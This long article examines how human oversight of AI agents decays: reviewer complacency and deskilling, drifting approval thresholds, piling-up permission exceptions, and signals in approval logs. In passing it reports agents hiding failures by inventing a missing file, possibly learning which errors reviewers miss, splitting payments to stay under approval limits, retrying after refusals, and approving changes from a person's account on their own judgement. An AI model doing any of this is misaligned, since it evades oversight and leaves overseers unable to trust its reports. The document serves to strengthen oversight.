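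This is a large drop for three months, and AI may not be the only cause. The centres carried out almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been more rushed or seen different kinds of patients, although the result held after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

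A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, not a significant change. The seven less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either, although some performed few examinations in the final phase.

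Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

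Reviewing an agent's work may erode skills more than using AI in colonoscopy does. The doctors still handled the instrument and examined the patient themselves, but a reviewer may stop doing the underlying work altogether, and new employees may never learn it. This is a good reason to expect some loss of skill over the years, but the colonoscopy studies are too short and too different from agent review for us to estimate how much.

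### When checking less makes sense

Someone who checks a reliable agent less often may be making a sensible choice. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, a check is worthwhile for the organisation if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs:

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose a careful check of an invoice takes 15 minutes and costs the company 10 euros. At launch, checking a payment of 4,000 euros prevents an average loss of 5% × 80% × 4,000 = 160 euros, so the check is worth making. Checking a payment of 200 euros prevents an average loss of only 8 euros, so it makes sense to let the agent handle small payments alone. If a new model cut the error rate from 5% to 0.2%, checking the larger payment would prevent an average loss of only 6.40 euros, and the company could put the reviewer's time to better use.

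The reviewer weighs a check differently from the company, because the reviewer spends the 15 minutes and the company bears the loss. Reviewers get no thanks for a careful check that finds nothing, and an error they miss may never be discovered. Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make reliance on automation "both socially and cognitively rational". So a reviewer can have good personal reasons to stop checking while the company still needs the checks.

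Personal experience is also a poor guide to rare, large losses. Suppose one in 1,000 of the larger invoices is a forgery for 60,000 euros. At 100 larger invoices a month, forgeries would cost the company an average of 6,000 euros a month if nobody stopped them. Yet there is a 55% chance that none will arrive in the first six months. It is understandable for a reviewer to relax after six months without a forgery, but that is too short a period to show that the risk is low.

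Even a reviewer who judges the agent correctly can cause trouble by reviewing less carefully without telling anyone, because the company's approval threshold is still based on the original catch rate.

### Targets and conflicts of interest

Managers can weaken review without changing the approval rules. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, and each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved far more without comment. An output target gives people a reason to approve quickly, while nothing comparable rewards them for finding an error. The data do not separate the effect of the target from that of the extra work, and the firm was also introducing automated review.

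Reviewers can also become less careful when they benefit from approval. Developers who use a coding agent want the feature finished, and each rejected command delays it. Agarwal and colleagues found that these developers are often the only people who examine the agent's code. At the invoice company, a purchasing manager might be waiting for a delivery that the supplier will send only after payment. That manager would be a poor choice to review the payment, even if they know the supplier well.

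*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats output targets and a personal stake in approval as discouraging careful review. This is plausible but rests on reasoning about incentives. A direct test would compare the catch rates of reviewers with and without a stake in the result.

### How organisations get used to deviations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation can come to accept what it once considered a warning sign. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

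Engineers had known for years that these rings were sometimes damaged in flight, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to consider the risk acceptable and recorded their decision. The shuttles kept returning safely, so the engineers came to expect damage that had once surprised them. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers reversed it.

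In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable in light of earlier ones. The same could happen at the invoice company. Wrong payments reach 10,500 euros one month, above the board's limit of 10,000, and the finance department blames a busy quarter. A few months later they reach 12,000, and the department blames a new supplier. After a year, nobody comments when they reach 14,000, although the board never raised the limit.

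Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, has applied the idea to AI agents. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* (2026), he compares reviewers with emergency-room nurses. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to go from reviewing well to reviewing poorly "pretty quickly".

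This example is closer to alert fatigue than to Vaughan's idea. The nurse stops responding although the hospital's standard has not changed, whereas NASA changed its standard through formal decisions. The difference matters because even a well-rested, attentive reviewer can apply a standard that has become too loose.

Brandwine presents no measurements, and Amazon itself evidently still expects some human review to work. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how the company added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, after an incident in which an AI agent drew advice from an outdated internal wiki and customers' orders were lost.

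Vaughan's explanation fits the disaster well, but it comes from a single case reconstructed afterwards. Many organisations probably tolerate small deviations for years without harm, and nobody investigates those cases. Normalisation of deviance could plausibly explain how tolerance for an agent's errors grows, but no study has yet measured this.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi combine several of these causes to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can follow, so the person falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, they practise the underlying work less and lose track of what the agent is doing. As the agent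 becomes more capable, they become less prepared for the rare cases when they need to intervene.

Mitchell and her co-authors then suggest that careless approvals could make the agents themselves worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond to them. If they count a tired reviewer's approval as a sign of good work, training could reward confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These would make careful review harder still and lead to more careless approvals. Developers could cause this unintentionally by optimising for approval when approval no longer meant that anyone had checked the work.

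The parts of this loop have very different levels of support:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who rely on AI check less closely | Some experiments, mostly on AI assistants and older automation |
| Reviewers approve more harmful actions as a result | One experiment found a fall within a session; no published data over months |
| Developers use approvals of agents' actions as a training signal | Plausible, since human feedback and user behaviour already guide development, but not shown for this kind of approval |
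| Training makes agents' work easier to approve without making it better | Indirect: users prefer chatbots that agree with them, even when other people would not |
| Easier approval weakens review further | Conjecture |

The paper calls the loop "potential", which seems right. It also raises the more worrying possibility that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is likely to miss. In experiments, agents have sometimes hidden a failure, for example by making up a file they could not find. Whether an agent would adapt this behaviour to a particular reviewer's habits is an open question.

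Even the first half of the argument goes somewhat beyond its evidence. Many of the studies behind it are about people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and any skill they lost may have faded because they no longer did the work themselves. If so, an invoice reviewer who still processed some invoices by hand might oversee an agent for years without losing much skill, and the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" would be too strong.

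Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete, because agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also argue that people using a search engine judge the results it returns, while people using an agent have to authorise actions partway through a plan. They cite users' reports of failing attention and a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI.

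Authorising actions does differ from searching, but this makes adapting harder, not impossible. Users' reports and brain measurements don't show how many errors reviewers miss. Some evidence supports the objection. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which may be a better way to supervise it, and the Norwegian doctors kept their skills. The point about speed is stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again after the next update.

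Experienced reviewers also miss rare errors. The radiologists in the mammogram study had 5 to 30 years of practice and missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity affected them.

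## How does an approval threshold stop matching the risk an organisation will accept?

The approval threshold determines which payments the agent can make without asking, and even a perfectly attentive reviewer can't stop a wrong payment among them. If the agent starts to act more often, or to do different things, the total harm can exceed what the organisation will accept even though every action still complies with the threshold.

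### A better agent can cause larger losses

Suppose a company larger than the one in the earlier examples uses the same threshold, so its AI agent pays invoices of up to 1,000 euros without approval. The board accepts losses of up to 5,000 euros a month from these unreviewed payments. The company can estimate the actual loss as follows:

expected loss = number of unreviewed payments × error rate × average loss per error

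| | At launch | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed payments per month | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Wrong payments per month | 10 | 48 |
| Average loss per wrong payment | 300 euros | 350 euros |
| Expected loss per month | 3,000 euros | 16,800 euros |

The agent became more accurate over those nine months, and the expected loss per payment fell slightly, from 1.50 to 1.40 euros. But the agent made six times as many payments, so the total expected loss rose to more than three times what the board accepts. The error rate would have had to fall to about 0.12% to keep the total within 5,000 euros at the new volume.

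If the loss grew at a steady rate, it passed 5,000 euros in the third month. Managers could easily have missed this, because the figures they usually see showed that the error rate was falling and that the agent never paid more than 1,000 euros without approval.

Better statistics at launch would not have prevented the problem. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for choosing an escalation rule before deployment and keeping it fixed afterwards. The method is a good way to choose a threshold. It guarantees that the work will very probably meet the organisation's quality standard, but it does not limit the total loss. The invoice agent would have met a standard of at most 0.5% wrong payments in both periods.

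*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting percentages into expected numbers of cases at the agent's actual volume, and recalibrating after significant changes to agents, tools or workload. The advice is about how many cases will reach human reviewers, but the same conversion works for losses.

The board might decide that a company paying six times as many invoices can bear a larger loss. Until it does, a loss of 16,800 euros a month exceeds the tolerance, even though no reviewer did anything wrong.

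### New models and new tools

Some agents decide for themselves when to ask a person for approval. Replacing the model behind such an agent can change the threshold in practice, even if the written instructions stay the same.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the decision using a hint whose accuracy it knew, then chose either to act on its prediction or to pass the case to a person. The paper used these choices to estimate how accurate the hint had to be before a model would act alone half the time.

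The accuracy at which models acted alone half the time varied widely, even within a family. It was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two models in the Qwen3.5 family, it was 56% and 81%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better answers would also get an agent that asked for help much less often.

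Instructions only partly solved the problem. Telling the smaller Qwen model that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. That share reached 79% when the model could also reason at length before choosing. Training the model to calculate the expected cost made its choices almost perfect, as long as it had a reliable estimate of how accurate its prediction was likely to be.

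The test used simple choices between two options, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so we can infer little about current agents from the exact percentages. But the differences are large enough that, after every change of model, an organisation should test which decisions its agent escalates. A limit in the payment software is safer in this respect because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

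New tools can open a way around such a limit. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined about 177,000 publicly available tools that agents can connect to through a common standard. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of public tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since some people never use the tools they download. The data also exclude companies' private tools.

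General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser, also grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and they are harder to cover with a threshold. If the larger company's 1,000-euro limit is built into its payment tool, the limit does not apply when the agent pays by card on a supplier's website. IMDA recommends blocking by default any new kind of action that the organisation has no approval policy for. The company would then have to set a policy on browser payments before the agent could make one.

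### Large payments in small parts

Three payments of 900 euros to the same supplier carry about the same risk as one of 2,700 euros, but none of the three needs approval. People have long split payments this way to avoid spending limits. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) reports that auditors found intentional invoice splitting on purchasing cards at 13 of 26 large agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales.

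An AI agent might split payments for innocent reasons, such as a supplier billing each delivery separately. It might also find that small payments go through immediately while large ones wait for approval, and split a payment to finish its task sooner. How often agents do this is unknown, but the loss is the same whether or not the agent split the payments to avoid approval.

Other kinds of action can add up in the same way. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) mentions a coding agent that reads a password, writes it into a public file and then uploads the file. A rule that checks one action at a time may not flag any of these steps. For payments, the company can apply the threshold to the total a supplier receives within a week, but a rule that covers every dangerous sequence of commands is much harder to write.

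### Price changes and outdated settings

Rising prices loosen a threshold set in units and tighten one set in money. Suppose an agent may order up to 50 units of a spare part without approval, and the price per unit rises from 20 to 35 euros. The largest order that nobody reviews then rises from 1,000 to 1,750 euros. If the threshold is instead set at 1,000 euros, more ordinary purchases pass it as prices rise, and the reviewer gets more of them without any increase in risk. These extra reviews take up time that the reviewer needs for other cases.

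The organisation may also change its tolerance and forget to change the software. If the larger company's board halved its tolerance to 2,500 euros a month, the payment system would go on approving invoices of up to 1,000 euros until someone edited the setting. Someone would also have to work out the new limit, because the board's tolerance is for monthly losses and the software limits each payment.

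An older audit of human spending authority illustrates how far written authority and software permissions can diverge. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Audit of the implementation of delegation of authority within SAP* compared managers' signed authorisations with what the department's accounting software allowed them to do, and found at least one error in 45% of 114 files. Some managers had received the power to issue payments without requesting it, and some authorisations had no end date. The department had no formal process for withdrawing authority when someone changed jobs.

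Many of these errors were in the paperwork, such as a missing date on a signature. The department's managers attributed much of the problem to the recent move to a new accounting system. The auditors also examined 114 transactions and found no one who had approved a payment without the right authority. So the audit is good evidence that software settings can differ from written rules, but it does not show that the difference led to wrong payments.

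Few organisations seem to check such limits routinely. Auditors closely examined the card policies of six New South Wales agencies and found that four did not require regular reviews of whether card limits were still appropriate. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent IMDA describes, avoids the problem by making the authorisation expire. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a new one that caps the total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything above the cap. This works well for payroll, where the company knows roughly what it will pay. It would be harder for invoices, which vary more from month to month.

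### Exceptions that pile up

In Claude Code, the user approves each shell command unless a standing permission already allows it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, such as Python's. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, and a Python program can delete files or start other programs, so in practice these users had allowed almost everything too. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

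The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about one percentage point a week, probably in part because the permissions don't expire. A user who writes one counts as having it in every later month unless they delete it, so the share could rise even if users were no more willing to grant new permissions than before. But the risk is the same either way, because an old permission lets a dangerous command through as easily as a new one.

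While Anthropic's automated check is on, it ignores the broadest permissions. Those permissions stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so someone who turns off the check to approve commands personally may find that the agent asks about very few of them.

In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command lasts for the whole project. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a command resembles a permitted one but looks riskier, for instance because it includes a second instruction that writes to a file.

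Exceptions are hard to control because each one is reasonable by itself. Suppose the larger company's finance department exempts a reliable supplier from approval. The supplier sends 10 invoices a month, averaging 4,000 euros, and 0.5% of them are wrong. If the company loses the full amount of each wrong invoice, the exemption adds 200 euros to the expected monthly loss, which seems too little to discuss. After 25 such exemptions, the added loss is 5,000 euros a month, the most the board accepts for all unreviewed payments.

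### When is a review worth its cost?

So far, the calculations have concerned the total loss. An organisation also needs to know which individual actions are worth reviewing.

As with the 15-minute invoice check earlier, a review is worthwhile if the error rate times the catch rate times the loss per error is greater than the cost of the review. Dividing by the error rate and the catch rate gives the break-even loss, above which a review pays for itself:

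break-even loss = cost of a review / (error rate × catch rate)

Suppose 0.5% of payments are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a review costs 4 euros. The break-even loss is then 4 / (0.005 × 0.8) = 1,000 euros. If the company loses the full amount of a wrong payment, this justifies its threshold of 1,000 euros. A fuller calculation would add the cost of false alarms, such as late fees on acceptable invoices that the reviewer rejects, which would raise the break-even loss somewhat.

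DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a similar rule for agents, but they assume that the person is always right, which would make the break-even loss only 800 euros. Operations researchers have long accounted for imperfect checks. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a letter in *Operations Research*, gives a rule for deciding whether inspections are worthwhile, based on the cost of failures and the likelihood of detecting them.

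If the catch rate falls to 20%, the break-even loss rises to 4 / (0.005 × 0.2) = 4,000 euros. Reviewing smaller payments in this way then costs more than it saves, but that alone doesn't justify raising the threshold to 4,000 euros, because the company may be unable to absorb the losses from leaving those payments unchecked.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments a month between 1,000 and 4,000 euros, averaging 2,000 euros. At an error rate of 0.5%, five of them are wrong, worth 10,000 euros. The company's options compare as follows:

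| Monthly cost in euros | Wrong payments that go through | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weak review (20% catch rate) | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Raise the threshold to 4,000 euros | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Repair the review (80% catch rate) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Raising the threshold saves 2,000 euros a month compared with the weak review, while repairing the review saves 6,000 euros and prevents four-fifths of the loss. The company should therefore be willing to spend a lot on the repair. It could also replace the reviewer with something that catches more errors, such as software that compares each invoice with the original order.

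If the company raised its threshold whenever the catch rate fell, it would respond to careless review by reviewing fewer payments. At a catch rate of 10%, the break-even loss would be 8,000 euros, and even more payments would go unchecked. If the company cannot fix or replace the review at a reasonable cost, dropping it may still be the best choice. But then 10,000 euros more in wrong payments would go through unreviewed each month, and only someone with the authority to accept that loss should make the decision. The company would also need to know its true catch rate, which it can learn only by testing its reviewers.

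### When more review does not help

The break-even rule can imply raising the threshold when the board's risk tolerance requires lowering it. Nine months after launch, the larger company's agent makes errors in 0.4% of payments, which raises the break-even loss to 1,250 euros. Judged payment by payment, the 1,000-euro threshold is now too strict. Yet errors in the unreviewed payments below it cost the company 16,800 euros a month, far more than the board accepts.

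Lowering the threshold would be an expensive way to resolve this. To bring the loss down to 5,000 euros with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the company would have to review payments that account for about 88% of the expected loss. If it chose them at random, that would mean roughly 10,500 reviews a month, costing about 42,000 euros to prevent a loss of 11,800 euros. A cheap automatic check for duplicates and changed bank details would probably be better. Otherwise, the board could decide to accept the larger loss.

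The reviewer would also probably catch fewer than 80% of errors with thousands more invoices to check. Turan's paper explores this problem by simulating the review of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan considered 83 of the 125 dangerous enough to need a person's attention. A language model gave most of the actions a risk score, while simple rules handled the clear cases. All actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review.

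The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. Turan varied both the capacity and the share of actions that went to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
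|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions can get through because the agent doesn't escalate them, or because it escalates so many actions that the reviewer is exhausted by the time many of the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating everything lets 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate.

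Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The advantage of escalating less follows directly from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how many reviews a real person can handle. It is useful mainly for showing that more escalation can, in principle, make a system less safe.

Real reviewers may also gain less from a lighter load than the simulated one does. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping them fresh might help them catch only about 12 more in every 100, whereas the simulated reviewer goes from catching everything to catching one in five as its load grows. The simulation also doesn't support escalating very few actions. Even at the lowest reviewer capacity, the best policy escalated almost two-thirds of the actions, but about two-thirds of all the simulated actions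 were dangerous. In ordinary work, where most actions are safe, the best share would probably be much smaller.

### Detecting a mismatch

Banks face a similar problem with the software that flags suspicious transactions. New York's rules, as published by Justia, call for ongoing analysis of whether the thresholds in that software are still relevant. An organisation that uses AI agents can review its approval thresholds in the same way, with a few regular checks.

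The most important step is to calculate the expected loss from payments below the threshold every month and compare it with the company's tolerance. The company can easily get the number of payments from the agent's records. The error rate is harder to get because nobody reviews these payments, so the company has to audit a sample of them, as Dayos does with its simplest IT tickets.

When errors are rare, such a sample has to be large. If the larger company carefully checked 1,000 of its 12,000 payments, it would expect to find about four errors. The true monthly loss could then plausibly be anywhere from 4,600 to 43,000 euros, so the company couldn't be confident that it had exceeded its tolerance of 5,000. Checking 5,000 payments would narrow the range to about 10,000 to 26,000 euros, but at 4 euros each, the checks would cost 20,000 euros, more than the monthly loss. Combining smaller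 samples from several months would be more sensible, provided the agent had not changed in the meantime.

An alarm on payment volume can give an earlier warning. At launch, each unreviewed payment carried an expected loss of 1.50 euros, so a tolerance of 5,000 euros allowed about 3,300 payments a month. If the volume grew steadily, the company would have passed that number in the third month. It could then have re-estimated the error rate and decided what to do, without waiting for suppliers to complain.

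*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends deriving thresholds from an analysis of possible harms and of the risk the organisation accepts. Before changing the threshold, the company can then test alternatives by replaying recorded or simulated actions to see how many harmful ones each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would block. Replaying last month's payments with a threshold of 500 euros would show how many more invoices would reach the reviewer, but not whether the agent would start splitting payments to stay under the new threshold.

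Splitting may show up in the payment amounts. If many more payments fall between 900 and 1,000 euros than between 800 and 900, or if the number just below the threshold has grown since launch, someone should look at those payments. The explanation may be innocent, such as a popular service that costs 950 euros a month. Payments can also be split into parts well below the threshold, so the company should add up the payments to each supplier over a week or so.

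In New South Wales, internal auditors at the Department of Customer Service use software to look for possible split purchases, duplicates and missing documents, and send the results to line managers. The Audit Office of NSW presents this as good practice, but it also found that line managers at some agencies had approved employees' personal purchases as official spending. It may be better for someone who did not approve the original payments to investigate the results.

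An organisation can keep a register of exceptions that records what each one allows, who granted it and why, how much it adds to the expected loss, and when it expires. IMDA advises limiting an agent's authorisations to a period or a session by default. The software should enforce the expiry date, because people easily forget a date that is only in a spreadsheet. Even then, managers may renew exceptions out of habit. The Canadian auditors found that someone had entered 9999 as the end date for a manager's training, which made the date useless as a control.

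An organisation can also use the register to check whether past exceptions turned out well. ProSight's *Risk appetite and exceptions* advises banks to confirm that exceptions fit their stated risk appetite. It also suggests asking whether loans granted as exceptions performed as well as ordinary loans of the same type. The larger company could likewise compare the invoice error rates of exempt suppliers with those of suppliers whose invoices still go to a reviewer. If exempt suppliers have a higher error rate, the company should end the exemptions.

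### Judging past cases again

These checks show whether losses fit the stated tolerance, but not whether the people responsible still agree with that tolerance. One way to find out is to have them judge past cases again without knowing the outcomes.

For this to work, someone has to be responsible for the risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends naming the person or role that owns the decision to let an agent's proposal take effect. At the larger company, this might be the finance director. The director would receive a mix of payments the agent made alone and payments that went to a reviewer, without the dates, original decisions or outcomes, and would say whether a person should have approved each one first. Someone else would then compare the answers with what the threshold required.

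Suppose the director looks at 40 payments that the agent made alone and decides that 12 should have been reviewed. The threshold may be too loose. But if all 12 went to new suppliers, requiring approval for a supplier's first few invoices would help more than lowering the threshold for everyone. If the director would have let the agent make many of the reviewed payments alone, the threshold may be too strict.

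The company can also include cases that the same director judged at launch. If the director now accepts payments that seemed too risky then, their own tolerance has changed. There may be a good reason, such as better ways of recovering money. But if nobody can give one, the director may have got used to the losses, and the board should decide whether it agrees with the looser standard.

Having two people judge the same cases separately helps. Turan had a language model judge the 125 coding actions as three different reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept.

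These reviewers were AI personas with deliberately different attitudes, so the figure doesn't measure how much real managers would disagree. But if two directors did differ this much, they would have to agree on how much risk the company is willing to accept before anyone adjusted the threshold.

The evidence for judging cases again is indirect, and the method has weaknesses. The director gives up nothing by asking for more review, so the answers may be stricter than the company would want in practice. Limiting the number of payments the director can send to a reviewer would make the choice more realistic. The director also sees individual payments and not the total. After looking at 40 small invoices, the director might be happy for the agent to pay each one without review, not realising that the company wrongly makes 48 such payments each month.

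## Which signs of decay can be read from approval records?

A company that has checked its threshold still needs to know whether its reviewers examine the payments that reach them. The easiest place to look is the approval log, because most approval systems already record which account answered each request, what the answer was and when. However, the log does not contain the catch rate. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 testers approved a dangerous command, and an ordinary log would record those approvals in the same way as approvals of a harmless one. A log can therefore provide only indirect evidence, in the form of behaviour that tends to change when people stop reading carefully but can also change for other reasons.

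*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats approval records as evidence of how much an agent does on its own. If reviewers approve as a formality, an agent that officially waits for permission in practice acts without it. The paper recommends that firms support a claim of human approval with approval times, edit rates, rejection rates and quality checks on a sample of reviews.

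### What a change may mean

An ordinary log allows at least eight measures, and each can change for innocent reasons:

| Measure | Possible sign of weaker review | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It rises | The agent improves, or the system escalates different actions |
| Time per decision | It falls | The reviewer has learned the work |
| Extra time spent on complex actions | It shrinks | Software now checks the difficult parts |
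| Requests for more information | They stop | The agent now supplies the information unasked |
| Edits to the agent's proposals | They become rarer | The proposals are better, or the new screen has no edit button |
| Reversals after approval | They become more common | The company looks harder for errors, or its plans change |
| Differences between reviewers | One approves far more than the others | That reviewer gets the easier cases |
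| Bursts | Many approvals arrive within minutes | The reviewer read related items together |

A change in the mix of escalated actions can shift the approval rate a lot. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Participants in the ordinary approval condition approved 40% of the oversteps that permission prompts showed them. Participants who wrote their own permission policy approved 67%, but they saw only the oversteps that their policy left for them to decide. They may have been less careful, or their policy may already have dealt with the obvious cases. A company that changes its escalation rules should therefore not compare approval rates from before and after the change.

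Rejections are also hard to count accurately. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. One objection may therefore appear in the log as three rejections, or as a rejection followed by the approval of a very similar request.

Time per decision is easy to measure wrongly. In the GitHub data on 400 reviewers, Yu and colleagues found that the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while approvals rose and comments became rarer. They measured from when the agent submitted its work, so most of the increase was probably time before the reviewer began reading. To measure reading time, a company has to record when the reviewer opens a request as well as when they answer it. Even then, the figure includes any time the reviewer spends on other things with the request open.

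*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking for two patterns: review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, and review time that doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. The second looks more informative to me, because the first could just mean that reviewers have become faster with practice.

Even a practised reviewer should need longer for an invoice with 40 lines than for one with a single line. Suppose the invoice reviewer took 4 minutes over short invoices and 15 over long ones at launch. If short invoices take 2 minutes a year later and long ones take 8, practice could explain the change. If both take 2 minutes, the reviewer has probably stopped reading the long ones, unless software now compares them with the orders.

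The same paper proposes tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The suggestion is new and seems untested. Tracking these requests is more promising than recording which details the screen displayed, since practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on such details because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload.

Reviewers can edit an agent's proposed action only if the approval screen lets them. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, an example in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), offers both a simple confirmation and a mode that lets the reviewer change an action's details. A company that uses only the simple confirmation will record no edits, however careful its reviewers are.

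Written review comments are a similar measure for code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. But if agents write longer code for the same job, this rate falls even when reviewers comment as much as before.

The choice of denominator also matters. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, approvals without a comment stayed at about 50% of all pull requests. A manager who watched only that figure would have missed that the share reviewed with a comment almost halved.

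The wording of reviewers' comments seems to be of little use for detecting decay. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu and colleagues trained software to tell a reviewer's later comments from their earlier ones. The best version scored 0.74 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but always guessing "later" scored 0.71. The approval rate also tended to change before the technical detail in the comments did, so the comments gave no early warning.

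Reversals are closer to actual harm, but they happen late and only when someone notices the error. Their share of pull requests can also fall while their number rises, which gives a false impression of improvement. He and colleagues estimate that as AI use increased, reversals per developer grew about 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times.

Comparing reviewers works best when the company assigns cases to them at random, because a better agent then affects everyone's approval rate equally. Small differences can still be due to chance. If two equally strict reviewers each reject 6% of actions on average, their rejection counts after 100 decisions each will differ by six or more about one time in ten. Even when the difference is real, the reviewer who rejects more may be rejecting more acceptable actions.

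### Bursts, and approvals that no person gave

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work with coding agents at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. One afternoon, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests in ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. One of the engineers explained that review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, and the engineer then checks the agents' findings. This could explain a pace that looks impossible for a careful person working alone, but the approval record doesn't show how closely anyone checked these eight pull requests.

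Repeat approvals also create bursts. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI, on a quarter of the pull requests in the period, because the code changed after the review. In 29 of these cases, the change only brought in updates from the main branch. An engineer said that approving again took "close to zero" effort when the agent's own changes were the same. A company should exclude these repeat approvals before it looks for bursts.

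Yu and colleagues recommend a second check when one reviewer approves a long run of changes, but long runs are common even in careful review. A reviewer who rejects 6% of actions at random intervals will approve 50 in a row about once every 350 decisions.

A log may also contain approvals that no person gave. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes that people or their agents merged into Bashi AI's main code had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent submitted from Manji's account. Some of these approvals relayed Manji's decision, and others were based on the agent's own assessment, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which. In another case, an engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a problem first. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without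 the fix.

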